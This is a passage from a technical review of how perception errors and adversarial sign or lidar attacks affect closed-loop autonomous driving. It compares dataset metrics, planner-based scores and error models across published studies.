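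The rank correlation between this change and the rate of failure on the street was 0.56. Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that the five worst combinations of effect and strength on the recording included none of the five worst on the street. This mismatch is less damning than it sounds, because many combinations must have tied for worst on the street. They seem to have driven most combinations only once, each drive either succeeded or failed, and far more than five failed.

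Eight camera effects had an average squared error above 1.0 on the recording. Two were too slow to compute for use in the moving car, and the other six all made it fail. For effects with lower errors, the size of the error was a poor predictor of whether the car would fail. Artificial raindrops had an error of 0.80, but the car completed the route with them at full strength. A blur like that of patterned glass had an error of 0.23, but the car steered too sharply and failed at the three highest strengths.

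The dataset test compared the network's steering with its own output on the clean images, not with the correct steering, so it could not detect mistakes the network makes in good conditions. The researchers had also trained the network on the same street, though in a different season, so it might do worse elsewhere.

They then tested the car with separate perception and planning, which detects obstacles with lidar. The share of detections in the recording that disappeared when they disturbed the lidar data had a correlation of 0.40 with the failure rate on the street.

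## Sixteen object detectors whose dataset scores did predict driving

The evidence for dataset tests is much better for object detectors than for steering networks, which can do well on images and still leave their lane. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Tim Schreier and colleagues at the University of Tübingen tested 16 lidar detectors in the same simulated car. The car generally drove better and had fewer collisions with detectors that had better dataset scores.

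### One car, 16 detectors

The researchers trained eight detector designs and saved each one twice, after 36 and 72 hours of training. The rest of the car stayed the same. A tracker linked detections from frame to frame and estimated speeds, and a neural network called PlanT planned the path. The planner got the car's lane and the state of the traffic lights from the simulator, so the detectors only had to find other road users. The researchers tested each detector on 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in CARLA.

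One of the dataset scores was the broader nuScenes score, whose full name is the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

NDS = ½ · [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, e))]

Here e stands for each of the average errors in position (metres), size, orientation (radians), velocity (m/s) and attributes, measured on correctly detected objects. A detector with an mAP of 0.60 and errors of 0.3, 0.25, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 scores ½ · (0.60 + 0.71) = 0.655. Any error above 1 counts as 1, so a velocity error of 5 m/s lowers the score by the same amount as one of 1 m/s. Schreier and colleagues left out the attributes and counted a detection as correct if its centre was within 1 m of the true one.

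They then correlated each dataset score with CARLA's driving score and with the number of collisions (signs omitted).

| Dataset score | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes Detection Score | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| average precision, weighted by closeness | below 0.805 | 0.955 |
| average precision, weighted by accuracy of orientation | 0.742 | 0.894 |
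| average distance between planned paths | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| distance between the ends of planned paths | 0.703 | 0.653 |

The last two rows compare the path that PlanT chose using the detector's output with the path it chose using the true objects.

Plain average precision accounts for about 82% of the variation in collisions. Calculating the dataset scores took about four minutes, while driving the 36 routes took three days per detector, roughly a thousand times as long. Both findings strongly support using dataset scores to discard weak detectors before any simulation.

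The study is too small to show which score is best. With 16 independent models, a correlation of 0.85 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.62 to 0.95, and a correlation of 0.78 has one of about 0.47 to 0.92. But the 16 detectors came in pairs of the same design, so they provide less information than 16 independent ones would.

### Why detectors differ from steering networks

A steering network's error turns the wheels directly, but a detector's error can affect driving only through the tracker and the planner. In this car, the tracker passed an object to the planner, PlanT, only after following it for four consecutive frames, so a phantom object that appeared in just one frame never reached PlanT.

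Many other errors reach the planner without changing what it does. In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Pham Cong and Ho (2026) ran the same camera detector at low and high resolution on 3,376 nuScenes frames and passed the results to a simple braking controller. They scored the controller with a penalty for braking too little, braking unnecessarily or changing its command. The higher resolution changed the penalty in only 273 frames, or 8%.

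Detection errors are also less likely to build up than steering errors. PlanT got its lane information from the simulator, so a missed car would seldom have moved the ego vehicle out of position, and the detector probably kept receiving ordinary views of the road.

Other features of the experiment may have made the correlations higher than a developer should expect. Schreier and colleagues included the half-trained detectors to get more variety, and greater variety tends to raise a correlation, as it did for the 45 steering networks. This effect can be large. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) compared average precision with a planner-based score for every entry in the nuScenes detection contest. The rank correlation was 0.93 across all entries but only 0.47 among those with an mAP above 0.45.

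A bigger problem is that Schreier and colleagues calculated the dataset scores from frames logged during the closed-loop drives. If a detector missed a car and the ego vehicle hit it, the frames before the collision counted towards that detector's dataset score, but a recording made by another car would not contain them. The study therefore shows that detectors which make more errors during a drive also drive worse, but not how well a score from an independent dataset would have predicted the same drives. The four minutes also do not include the days of driving that produced the frames.

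### Ranking detectors and finding their failures

Each correlation uses one average per detector over all 36 routes, so a developer cannot use even a correlation of 0.955 to predict on which route the best detector will miss a pedestrian.

Pham Cong and Ho's results show that an average improvement can hide many worse decisions. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, the higher resolution cut the braking controller's total penalty by 52% but worsened 34% of the decisions it affected. On all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes, it worsened 47% of the decisions it affected, and the total penalty fell by only 1%, with a confidence interval from an 18% rise to a 17% fall.

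In one frame, the low-resolution detector missed a bus outside the car's path, which did no harm. The high-resolution detector found the bus, but the software misjudged its position from the image and placed it in the path, so the controller braked hard. Average precision on the image would have been higher for the high-resolution detector.

These were single decisions on recorded frames. Pham Cong and Ho also continued some of them in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. In the 70 cases where the detector's output changed the safety result over eight seconds, the single-frame verdict matched the direction of that change 57% of the time, which is not distinguishable from chance. So a better detector that causes a worse decision on one frame may not cause worse driving.

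A developer who has chosen a detector by its score still has to look for the situations where it fails. *EMPERROR* (2024) describes a search for plausible detection errors that would push the planned path in a given scene towards a safety violation.

### Weighting by closeness, direction and delay

The simplest way to include consequences in a dataset score is to give nearby objects more weight. With a weight of one divided by distance, a missed car 5 m away counts ten times as much as one 50 m away. Schreier and colleagues found that this weighting gave the dataset score its highest correlation with collisions. Its correlation with the driving score fell, which they think is because the weighting favours cautious cars that complete less of the route.

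An object's closeness alone does not show whether it is ahead or behind, or whether the detector placed it too near or too far away. Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025) propose a "planning-aware" average precision in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*. It rejects a detection that places the object's nearest surface more than 0.5 m too far away. They tested the score in nuPlan by shifting objects' true positions by 0.6 m and letting a planner drive.

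| Objects moved | mAP | Planning-aware score | Closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.928 |
| within 20 m, closer | 83.2 | 76.6 | 0.935 |
| within 20 m, farther away | 83.3 | 24.7 | 0.858 |
| beyond 20 m, closer | 77.3 | 79.2 | 0.931 |
| beyond 20 m, farther away | 77.3 | 25.0 | 0.925 |

For nearby objects, ordinary mAP is the same in both directions, although only one direction made the driving worse. The planning-aware score differs between the two. But for distant objects it falls just as far, to 25.0, while the driving score barely changes. Tanaka and colleagues write that their score represents the smaller effect of distant errors well, but their own figures contradict this.

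They also propose a score that includes delay, by comparing each detection with the object's position when the computation finishes. BEVFusion, which uses cameras and lidar, had a higher mAP than the lidar detector TransFusion-L (68.4 against 64.3). But on one graphics card, BEVFusion took 119 milliseconds per frame and TransFusion-L took 80, and BEVFusion scored lower when delay was included (49.2 against 53.6). With faster software on the same card, BEVFusion scored higher again (68.0 against 64.3). Which detector is better can therefore depend on the computer in the car.

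### Scores that ask a planner

Planner-based scores measure an error by how much it changes the plan. The best known is planning KL-divergence, or PKL, which Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million vehicle paths from nuScenes. For each quarter of a second over the next four seconds, it estimates how likely the car is to be in each 30 cm square of the road. The network does this once with the true objects and once with the detector's output:

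PKL = Σₜ Σₓ Pₜ(x) · log(Pₜ(x)/Qₜ(x))

Pₜ(x) is the probability of square x at time t given the true objects, and Qₜ(x) is the probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner has only two squares to consider at one moment, one for stopping and one for driving on. Given the true objects, it gives stopping a probability of 0.9. If a detector's error reduces this to 0.8, the PKL is 0.04. If the detector misses the pedestrian and the probability falls to 0.1, the PKL is 1.76.

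Philion and colleagues showed online workers pairs of detection errors that PKL and the nuScenes score ranked differently by danger. The workers agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 answers. This supports PKL as a measure of what people consider dangerous, but the study did not test driving, and some workers' comments suggested that they had misunderstood the task.

PKL also depends on how hard a scene is to drive through. Guo and colleagues found that one leading detector's mAP fell from 0.65 to 0.39 at night, while its PKL improved from 0.65 to 0.25. This may be because the roads were emptier, so its mistakes mattered less. The improved PKL may be accurate for those roads, but it would be a poor reason to trust the detector on a busy road at night.

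Schreier and colleagues tested the distance between the two planned paths instead of PKL. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) explains that the two measures are closely related when the planner always gives the same answer to the same input. The average distance predicted the driving score nearly as well as average precision did (0.78 against 0.81), but it was clearly worse at predicting collisions (0.77 against 0.90). Schreier and colleagues advise against relying on planner-based scores alone.

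Defenders of planner-based scores can reply, as Li and Yang (2023) had already argued in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, that a change of path is the wrong thing to measure. A wide detour around a phantom traffic cone changes a car's path a lot but harms nobody, while a slight swerve into a real cone changes the path very little.

Their alternative uses the planner's own costs. If a* is the best action given the true objects and a is another action, the effect of the error is

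Δ = [U(a*) − U(a)] with the detected objects − [U(a*) − U(a)] with the true objects

where U is the utility that the planner expects from an action. The score is the lowest Δ over all the alternatives.

In one example, a cone stands at the side of the road. Driving on has a utility of 0 if the path is clear and −10 if the car hits the cone, and braking hard always has a utility of −5. With the cone's true position, driving on is better than braking by 5. If the detector places the cone in the car's path, driving on is worse by 5, so Δ is −10. If the detector places it on the opposite side of the road, outside the path, Δ is 0, although the position error is larger.

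Li and Yang asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenarios on which their score disagreed with another score. The drivers preferred Li and Yang's score to PKL 61% of the time and to the nuScenes score 82% of the time. Li and Yang did not correlate their score with closed-loop driving. Schreier and colleagues left it out because they considered it unsuitable for neural planners, although Li and Yang did apply it to the neural planner behind PKL. Li and Yang explain how path distance could miss dangerous errors, but they have not shown that their score predicts collisions better than average precision does.

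### Measuring the effort of avoiding a collision

Kaul and colleagues avoid the need for a planner by calculating how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of an error. Their 2026 paper defines three measures.

- **False Speed Reduction** applies to phantom objects. It multiplies the time that the phantom lasts by the average braking it would require.
- **Maximum Deceleration Rate** applies to missed objects. It is the hardest braking required in any frame where the detector misses the object, with a cap of 10 m/s².
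- **Lateral Evasion Acceleration** applies to both. It is the sideways acceleration needed to steer clear, 2y/T² for a sideways movement y in a time T.

The stopping formula gives the braking that a phantom requires in each frame, using the speed at which the car approaches the phantom instead of the car's own speed. One phantom lasted 12 seconds and required average braking of 1.46 m/s², so its False Speed Reduction was 17.5 m/s. Another required 6.4 m/s² but lasted only 1.5 seconds and scored about 9.5 m/s.

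These totals are not speeds that a real car would lose, because the recorded car never reacts to the phantom and the calculation keeps adding braking after a real car would have stopped. The worst phantom scored 200 m/s, or 720 km/h.

The measures can still reveal differences between perception systems. These are the results for cars in nuScenes, where a phantom counts once for as long as the system tracks it:

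| System | Recall | Phantoms | Total False Speed Reduction | Total Maximum Deceleration Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 0.70 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s | 7,550 m/s² |
| CenterPoint | 0.67 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s | 8,247 m/s² |
| BEVFusion | 0.60 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s | 9,766 m/s² |

AB3DMOT produced fewer phantoms than CenterPoint, but they lasted longer or required harder braking, so its total was higher. On a second dataset, Argoverse 2, these two systems ranked in the opposite order. BEVFusion had by far the fewest phantoms and missed the most cars. This trade-off may come partly from the settings, because Kaul and colleagues used the same minimum confidence for all three systems, and the same minimum can be stricter for one system than for another.

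The number of dangerous errors depends even more on which objects the method treats as able to collide with the car. With the standard rule, which allows for a wide range of possible movements, Kaul and colleagues counted 2,946 missed objects as critical or worse. With a stricter rule that predicts a single path for each vehicle, they counted 47. The measures are useful for choosing recordings to examine, but no one has yet shown that they correlate with closed-loop driving.

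### The same error with a different planner

Schreier and colleagues tested all 16 detectors with the planner PlanT, and they warn that other planners may rely on different information about objects. Even a change in braking can alter which error matters most. Li and Yang compared two cars travelling at 14 m/s (50 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The car that could brake at up to 4 m/s² needed about 30 m to stop, and the one that could brake at up to 6 m/s² needed about 20 m.

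For the car with gentler braking, their score rated a missed obstacle at 30 m as worse than one at 20 or 25 m, because at the shorter distances the car would crash even if it detected the obstacle. The car with stronger brakes could still stop from 20 or 25 m, so a miss there would cause an avoidable crash. PKL and a closeness-weighted score both rated the nearest miss as the worst for either car.

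Failing to detect closer obstacles is still serious for the gentler car. By the stopping formula, the car would hit an obstacle 20 m away at about 32 km/h if it detected the obstacle, and at 50 km/h if it did not.

Pham Cong and Ho found the same dependence with real detector output. The switch to higher resolution changed the results of two planners in the same 79 frames, and in 40 of them it helped one planner and harmed the other. In nuPlan, the switch changed the safety result in 45 of 1,440 situations for a planner called PDM-Closed, but in only five for IDM, a simple car-following rule.

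A developer can map this dependence by adding imaginary objects to a scene. Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, do this with a controller that keeps its speed, decelerates if an object requires braking of at least 1 m/s², and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². It considers objects up to 80 m ahead in a corridor 2.4 m wide. For a stationary object in that corridor, and ignoring the reaction time, these thresholds give roughly the following distances within which a missed object would change the controller's action:

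| Speed | Keeping speed | Already decelerating | Already braking hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 35 m | 10 m | none |
| 50 km/h | 80 m | 28 m | none |

If a car travelling at 50 km/h fails to detect a pedestrian 50 m ahead, the error changes the car's action when the road otherwise looks clear, but not when the car is already slowing for a truck.

Pham Cong and colleagues use such maps while the car is driving. A detector first processes the whole image at low resolution. It then processes at higher resolution only the areas where an unseen object would change the action and the detections that the current action depends on. On a curved path, the controller made the same decisions as with full high-resolution detection in 97.1% to 98.5% of frames on three datasets when the map was for that path, and in 94.6% to 97.1% when the map was for a straight path.

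They also tested the method in closed-loop braking, driving each of 155 CARLA routes three times. The car braked hard unnecessarily 3.1 times per drive, compared with 4.0 when the detector processed the whole image at the higher resolution. It also had fewer preventable collisions (0.4% of drives against 1.1%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

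## Detection failures that did and did not cause a violation

Printed patterns on a stop sign can make an object detector miss the sign. Security researchers usually measure such an attack by the share of video frames in which the detector fails, without checking whether a car would drive past the sign. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested published attacks on a complete simulated car. One detector missed the altered sign in an average of 71% of frames, but the car always stopped. In tests of other cars, much smaller detection losses ended in collisions.

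### Why the car stopped at signs its detector kept missing

The researchers tested five combinations of three attacks and four detectors. They printed the altered signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them from 45 m away down to 4 m. They divided this distance into nine ranges and measured how often each detector found the sign in each range.

A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h). The simulator supplied a correct detection of the sign in each frame. The researchers deleted these detections at random, at the same rate as the real detector had missed the filmed sign at that distance. The rest of the car's software was a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

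| Detector | Misses, clean sign | Misses, altered sign | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 66% | 71% | 0% |
| YOLO v3 (two attacks) | 44% | 53% with either attack | 0% |
| YOLO v5 | 26% | 41% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5% | 0% |

(The miss rates are averages over the nine distance ranges.)

The alterations had less effect than the miss rates suggest. YOLO v2, an old detector, never found even the clean sign beyond 20 m, which covers five of the nine distance ranges. Between 10 and 20 m, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one.

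Most of the misses also came too early to matter. A sign of width L at a distance D has a width in the image of

s = f·L/D

where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, a car takes as long to get from 40 m to 20 m as from 20 m to the sign, so the sign looks small in most frames. The designers of the published attacks had given all image sizes equal weight, and they had not considered at which distances a car needs to detect the sign. At 30 mph, the simulated car needed about 15 m to brake. Between 15 and 20 m, YOLO v3 still found one of its two altered signs in 90% of frames.

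The tracker kept the sign in the car's list of objects despite the remaining missed detections, so the sign was still there when the car had to brake. A typical tracker starts to follow an object after several detections in a row and drops it only after several misses in a row (four and six, with Apollo's settings). If a detector misses 10% of frames independently, the chance that it misses any particular six frames in a row is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

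Random deletion probably made tracking easier than it would be with a real detector. Consecutive video frames look much alike, so a real detector that misses a sign in one frame is likely to miss it in the next. If it misses the sign in 10% of frames, those misses could be consecutive and last half a second, long enough for the tracker to drop the sign.

### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then adapted two of the attacks to the distances at which this car has to react.

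| Detector | Misses, original attack | Misses, adapted attack | Violations, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71% | 88% | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53% | 70% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41% | 62% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

Each violation rate comes from only ten runs, and the researchers had to change the attack further to get the 10% rate. They left out speeds at which the car did not always stop for the clean sign.

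The average miss rate is a poor predictor of violations in these results. A partly adapted attack raised it only from 71% to 74% for YOLO v2, but the car ran the stop sign in nine out of ten trials at 25 mph. At distances of 15 to 20 m, the attack raised the miss rate from 65% to 99%.

The adapted attacks relied on full knowledge of the detector, which an outsider would not normally have for a production car. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published attacks on four recent cars from major brands without that knowledge. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the car displayed the correct sign in all three runs. Both successful attacks were on the same car's recognition of stop signs. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 52% on detectors the attacks were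 not designed for.

The researchers suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the difference. Three of the four cars remembered a sign they had seen for only one second, even after the researchers hid it for a minute, and forgot it only after passing its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign, whereas a false sign has to be detected only once. For example, if a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and a 90% chance of missing it each time, it misses the sign completely in 35% of cases. If it instead has a 10% chance of detecting a nonexistent sign each time, it remembers one in 65% of cases.

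But memory does not explain the results very well, because the only car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that two attacks fooled had it. The tests also ran at 5 mph and recorded only which sign the car displayed, not whether it would have braked.

### How SimsV searches for Apollo's blind spots

Apollo also misses ordinary, unaltered objects. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a tool for finding scenes where this happens and seeing what the car does next.

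SimsV starts with ten simple scenes, each containing one randomly chosen object such as a pedestrian or a car. It then changes a scene by adding or removing an object, swapping two objects, moving one by a metre, turning one by 90 degrees or changing its speed. A simulator produces camera and lidar data for the new scene, and Apollo 7.0 drives through it for five seconds. If the new scene activates parts of Apollo's neural networks that the previous scene did not, SimsV keeps it for further changes. Another version of the search keeps scenes in which Apollo misses more objects.

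SimsV compares Apollo's list of objects with the simulator's ground truth ten times a second. It matches pedestrians with pedestrians and vehicles with vehicles to minimize the total distance between paired objects. As Pham and colleagues describe the method, it has no maximum distance for a pair, so an object that Apollo puts in the wrong place can still count as detected. SimsV then calculates the precision and recall for each frame, and a "perception rate" for each object, which is the share of frames in which Apollo detects it.

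In 300 rounds with both camera and lidar, the median recall was 0.6, so in half of the rounds Apollo missed at least four in ten objects on average. (The paper's text gives six in ten, which contradicts its median.) The median perception rate was 0.8 for vehicles but only 0.3 for pedestrians. False detections were less of a problem, with an average precision below 50% in only 15 rounds. The scenes were easy in one respect, since they contained at most three objects, all within 56 m.

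### The deer and the flickering pedestrian

Pham and colleagues ran 1,200 rounds, including tests with a single sensor and with the other version of the search. They picked rounds with many errors, errors close to the car, or objects near its path, and let Apollo continue driving for a total of 45 seconds. They report 11 rounds with bad outcomes, although their categories add up to 13: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases where the car ended up in the wrong place.

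Eleven out of 1,200 is less than 1%, but the errors in the other 99% were not necessarily harmless, because the researchers let only selected rounds continue and five seconds is often too short for an error to cause a collision.

In one collision, Apollo turned left at a junction and hit a deer that was crossing the street. Apollo never detected the deer while it was in the junction, so the deer was not in the list of objects and no planner could have avoided it. When the researchers replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo did not hit the pedestrian.

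Another collision involved a pedestrian whom Apollo detected in 45% of frames during the last few seconds. Apollo first planned a path that took the pedestrian into account, then stopped detecting them for a few frames and planned a new path as if they were not there. About half a second before impact, it began to detect the pedestrian in every frame and braked, but too late.

SimsV reads Apollo's output after tracking, so the tracker had not filled these gaps. In the stop-sign study, a tracker still worked at high miss rates, but the misses were spread out at random. The pedestrian collision suggests that this result may not hold for the consecutive misses that a real perception model produces.

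In the four cases where the car ended up in the wrong place, perception was only part of the cause. Apollo detected a pedestrian late but still slowed down in time. It then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting for them to pass, which took it off its planned path and, in one case, into the sidewalk.

### Small losses and large effects

Two later studies disagree about how easily errors in one module cause the whole car to fail. One of them, *MoDitector* (2025), added random noise to the outputs of a car's perception, prediction and planning modules. With moderate noise, at most 17% of runs failed, and only extreme noise had a large effect. One likely reason is that random errors partly cancel out from one frame to the next. Errors don't cancel out this way when a detector places a car too far away in every frame.

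By contrast, in Lambertenghi and colleagues' lidar tests with a real car on a public street, some small losses made the car fail while some larger ones did not.

| Disturbance | Detections lost on the recording, at worst | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| random removal of lidar points | 35% | completed the route at full strength |
| fewer laser beams | 35% | collision at two of three strengths |
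| impulse noise (scattered large errors) | 5% | failure at all three strengths, including two collisions |

Some of the differences may be due to chance, because the table appears to reflect a single drive at each strength. But the researchers also saw parked vehicles briefly vanish from the car's list of objects and reappear, much like the pedestrian in the Apollo collision, and an average over a whole recording hides such brief disappearances.

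### False detections and needless braking

In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested in simulation how errors inserted directly into the list of objects affect two simple controllers, an emergency brake and an adaptive cruise control. The emergency brake acted when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell below 1.2 seconds.

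In highway simulations, removing the car ahead from the list of detected objects for more than 0.4 seconds led to collisions in 27% of runs, compared with none without errors. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment, so it braked 0.6 seconds late on average. At 100 km/h, a car travels almost 17 m in that time.

A phantom object triggered emergency braking in 42% of highway runs, and in nearly three quarters of these cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 39% of the affected runs, the headway fell below 1.2 seconds after the false braking, which is uncomfortable but not necessarily dangerous. At 130 km/h, a headway of 1.2 seconds is 43 m. According to the German motorway study, a one-second false alarm would be expected to cause a severe rear-end collision only at gaps less than half as long.

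Ganiuly and colleagues then required an object to appear in three consecutive frames before the emergency brake could act. This cut false emergency braking by 64%, but the car may brake too late for a real pedestrian who flickers in and out of view. A separate rule slowed the car whenever its detections became unstable. When the system lost its detection of another car, this rule lowered the collision rate from 27% to 9%. It also lengthened journeys by about 7%.

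These percentages are only a rough guide because the figures for runs without errors are inconsistent. The time to collision reportedly never fell below 1.6 seconds in those runs, yet the emergency brake, set to trigger at 1.2 seconds, activated in 6% of them.

A phantom obstacle directly in front of the car caused both SimsV's single unnecessary stop and the false braking in this study. The two studies provide little evidence of how often production cars brake for phantoms, since Pham and colleagues were looking for failures and Ganiuly and colleagues created the phantoms themselves.

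### Whether harmless errors can be ignored

Most detection errors would not cause a crash, so developers have good reason to concentrate on those that change how the car drives. But an error that was harmless in one test might be harmful under other conditions, such as at a different speed.

Wang and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian wearing a T-shirt with a pattern that makes detectors miss people. At any given distance, the detectors' error rate was the same at every car speed, but the share of runs with a collision varied greatly with speed.

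| Detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 0% | 50% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 0% | 10% | 60% |

YOLO v3 missed the pedestrian in 4% of frames between 10 and 15 m, but in 76% between 20 and 25 m. At 25 mph, the car can brake in about 10 m, so it can detect the pedestrian late and still stop in time. At 35 mph, it needs about 20 m. A tester who drove only at 25 mph would have recorded no collisions with this detector and might have dismissed its errors as harmless. The effect of speed is clear, but the researchers give no results for a plain T-shirt, so the table does not show how many collisions the pattern caused.

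A software update could have a similar effect if it changed how the car brakes. None of these studies tested a real update, but Wang and colleagues varied the braking and the tracker's settings. They used YOLO v5, one of the original altered signs and a speed of 35 mph. When the car braked at 6.0 m/s², it stopped at the sign in all 30 runs. At 3.4 m/s², a gentler rate that passengers might prefer, it ran the sign in 11 of 30. Using a tracker that kept a lost object for 40 frames instead of six did not prevent this, because a tracker cannot keep a sign that the detector has not yet found.

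The alteration may not have caused all 11 violations. By the stopping formula, a car at 35 mph needs 36 m to stop at the gentler rate, and YOLO v5 detected even the clean sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m. The car still stopped in 19 runs, so it could probably brake harder than the nominal rate. The cause makes little difference to a developer, because a detector whose range was sufficient before the change is no longer sufficient after it.

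A wet road can also make a detector's range too short. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) judge detectors by whether they detect a stop sign with confidence before the car is within its stopping distance of the sign, and whether they keep doing so. With a reaction time of one second, a car at 30 mph needs 26 m to stop on dry asphalt and 51 m on wet asphalt, so a detector that becomes confident at 30 m passes only on the dry road. Their wet road is very slippery, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, but even at 0.5 the car would need 32 m, which is still more than the detector allows.

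A detection error that was harmless can also become a hazard when another road user moves. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a missed car in the left lane as an example of an error that need not affect driving. It then describes a car in the left lane that suddenly cuts in. If the detector still misses that car when it cuts in, the planner cannot brake for it.

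A developer can therefore set an error aside only for a particular combination of speed, road, traffic and software, just as the region of uncertainty applies to a whole car and not only to its classifier. It helps to record the margin as well as the result. Suppose a car starts to track a stop sign 22 m away and brakes at once at 6.0 m/s². It stops with 11.6 m to spare at 25 mph but only 1.6 m at 35 mph. Both runs would be recorded as passes, although with the gentler braking the faster car would overshoot by 14 m.

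A developer who has recorded the 22 m can repeat this calculation after every change to the brakes or the speed limit. The case of the flickering pedestrian is harder to check, because the collision depended on exactly when Apollo lost the pedestrian and what path it then planned. To find out whether a new planner would avoid the collision, a tester has to let it drive with the same sequence of missed and successful detections.

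## Replacing the perception system with a model of its mistakes

A tester can give a planner any sequence of missed and successful detections without rendering images, because the simulator stores the position of every road user. A perception error model takes this ground truth and returns what a real perception system would probably output. It leaves out some objects, shifts others and, in some versions, adds objects that do not exist. The planner then drives using the altered list of objects.

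A simulation that renders and processes images takes about ten times as much computation as one that doesn't, according to *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022). Rendered images may also cause mistakes that real ones do not. Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that a simulation does not need realistic images as long as its perception is wrong in the same situations as the real system's.

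Some researchers avoid images by giving the planner the ground truth unchanged. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system that reads exact positions from the simulator, even for a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper presents the resulting scores as an upper bound and lists adding noise and occlusion as future work.

### Measuring Apollo's errors and imitating them

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, fitted an error model to Apollo's perception software in five steps:

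1. They played the sensor data from all 1,000 nuScenes scenes through Apollo and recorded the objects it reported.
2. They paired reported objects with labelled ones up to 10 m apart. A labelled object without a partner counted as missed.
3. They divided the area around the car into 30-degree sectors and 10 m rings, and sorted the objects in each cell into four levels of visibility, from mostly hidden to mostly visible.
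4. For each cell and visibility level, they estimated how detections start and stop and how far the reported positions are from the true ones.
5. They smoothed the estimates, so that a cell with few objects takes its values mainly from its neighbours.

Two probabilities describe the detections: the chance that a detected object is still detected at the next step, and the chance that a missed object is found. This is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Another five numbers describe the position error, which changes the distance r and the angle θ of each detected object:

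reported r = true r · εᵣ

reported θ = true θ + ε_θ

The model draws both errors from a normal distribution for that cell. If εᵣ is 1.1, a car 30 m away appears to be 33 m away.

During a simulation, the model looks up each object's cell and visibility, determines whether Apollo detects it, shifts its position and sends the resulting object list to Apollo's planner. The planner's response moves the ego vehicle, so the test is still a closed loop.

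nuScenes has labels only twice a second, so a model trained on it cannot learn about misses shorter than half a second. A tester who runs the model at more steps per second also has to convert its probabilities. If a miss continues with a probability of 0.8 per step, it lasts 2.5 seconds on average at two steps a second, but only half a second at ten.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the frames are independent, the probability that it misses ten particular frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. In a Markov chain, only the first miss has a probability of 10%. Each later one depends on the probability c that a miss continues:

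P(ten misses) = 0.1 · c⁹

If c is 0.9, the result is 0.039, or one in 26. To keep the average miss rate at 10%, the detector must lose a detected pedestrian in only 1.1% of frames. The gaps in detection are fewer but last ten frames on average.

The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h on a dry road towards a pedestrian 40 m away. The car hits the pedestrian if the detector misses them in all of the first 28 frames, assuming the planner brakes at the first detection and keeps braking.

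| Chance that a miss continues | Average length of a gap | Chance of missing ten given frames | Chance of hitting the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent frames) | 1.1 frames | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10²⁸ |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 5,120 | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1 in 75 | 1 in 4,100 |
| 90% | 10 frames | 1 in 26 | 1 in 170 |

All four detectors have a recall of 90%, so a dataset test that counts misses cannot tell them apart.

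A real detector that misses an object tends to keep missing it. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) explains that whether a detector finds an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. Kaul and colleagues show an object that BEVFusion failed to detect for about 16 seconds, or 32 misses in a row even at two frames a second.

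*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) gives an example in which a tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a 10% miss rate, the probability of 14 consecutive misses is 10⁻¹⁴ if frames are independent, but one in 39 if each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

### Driving with imitated errors

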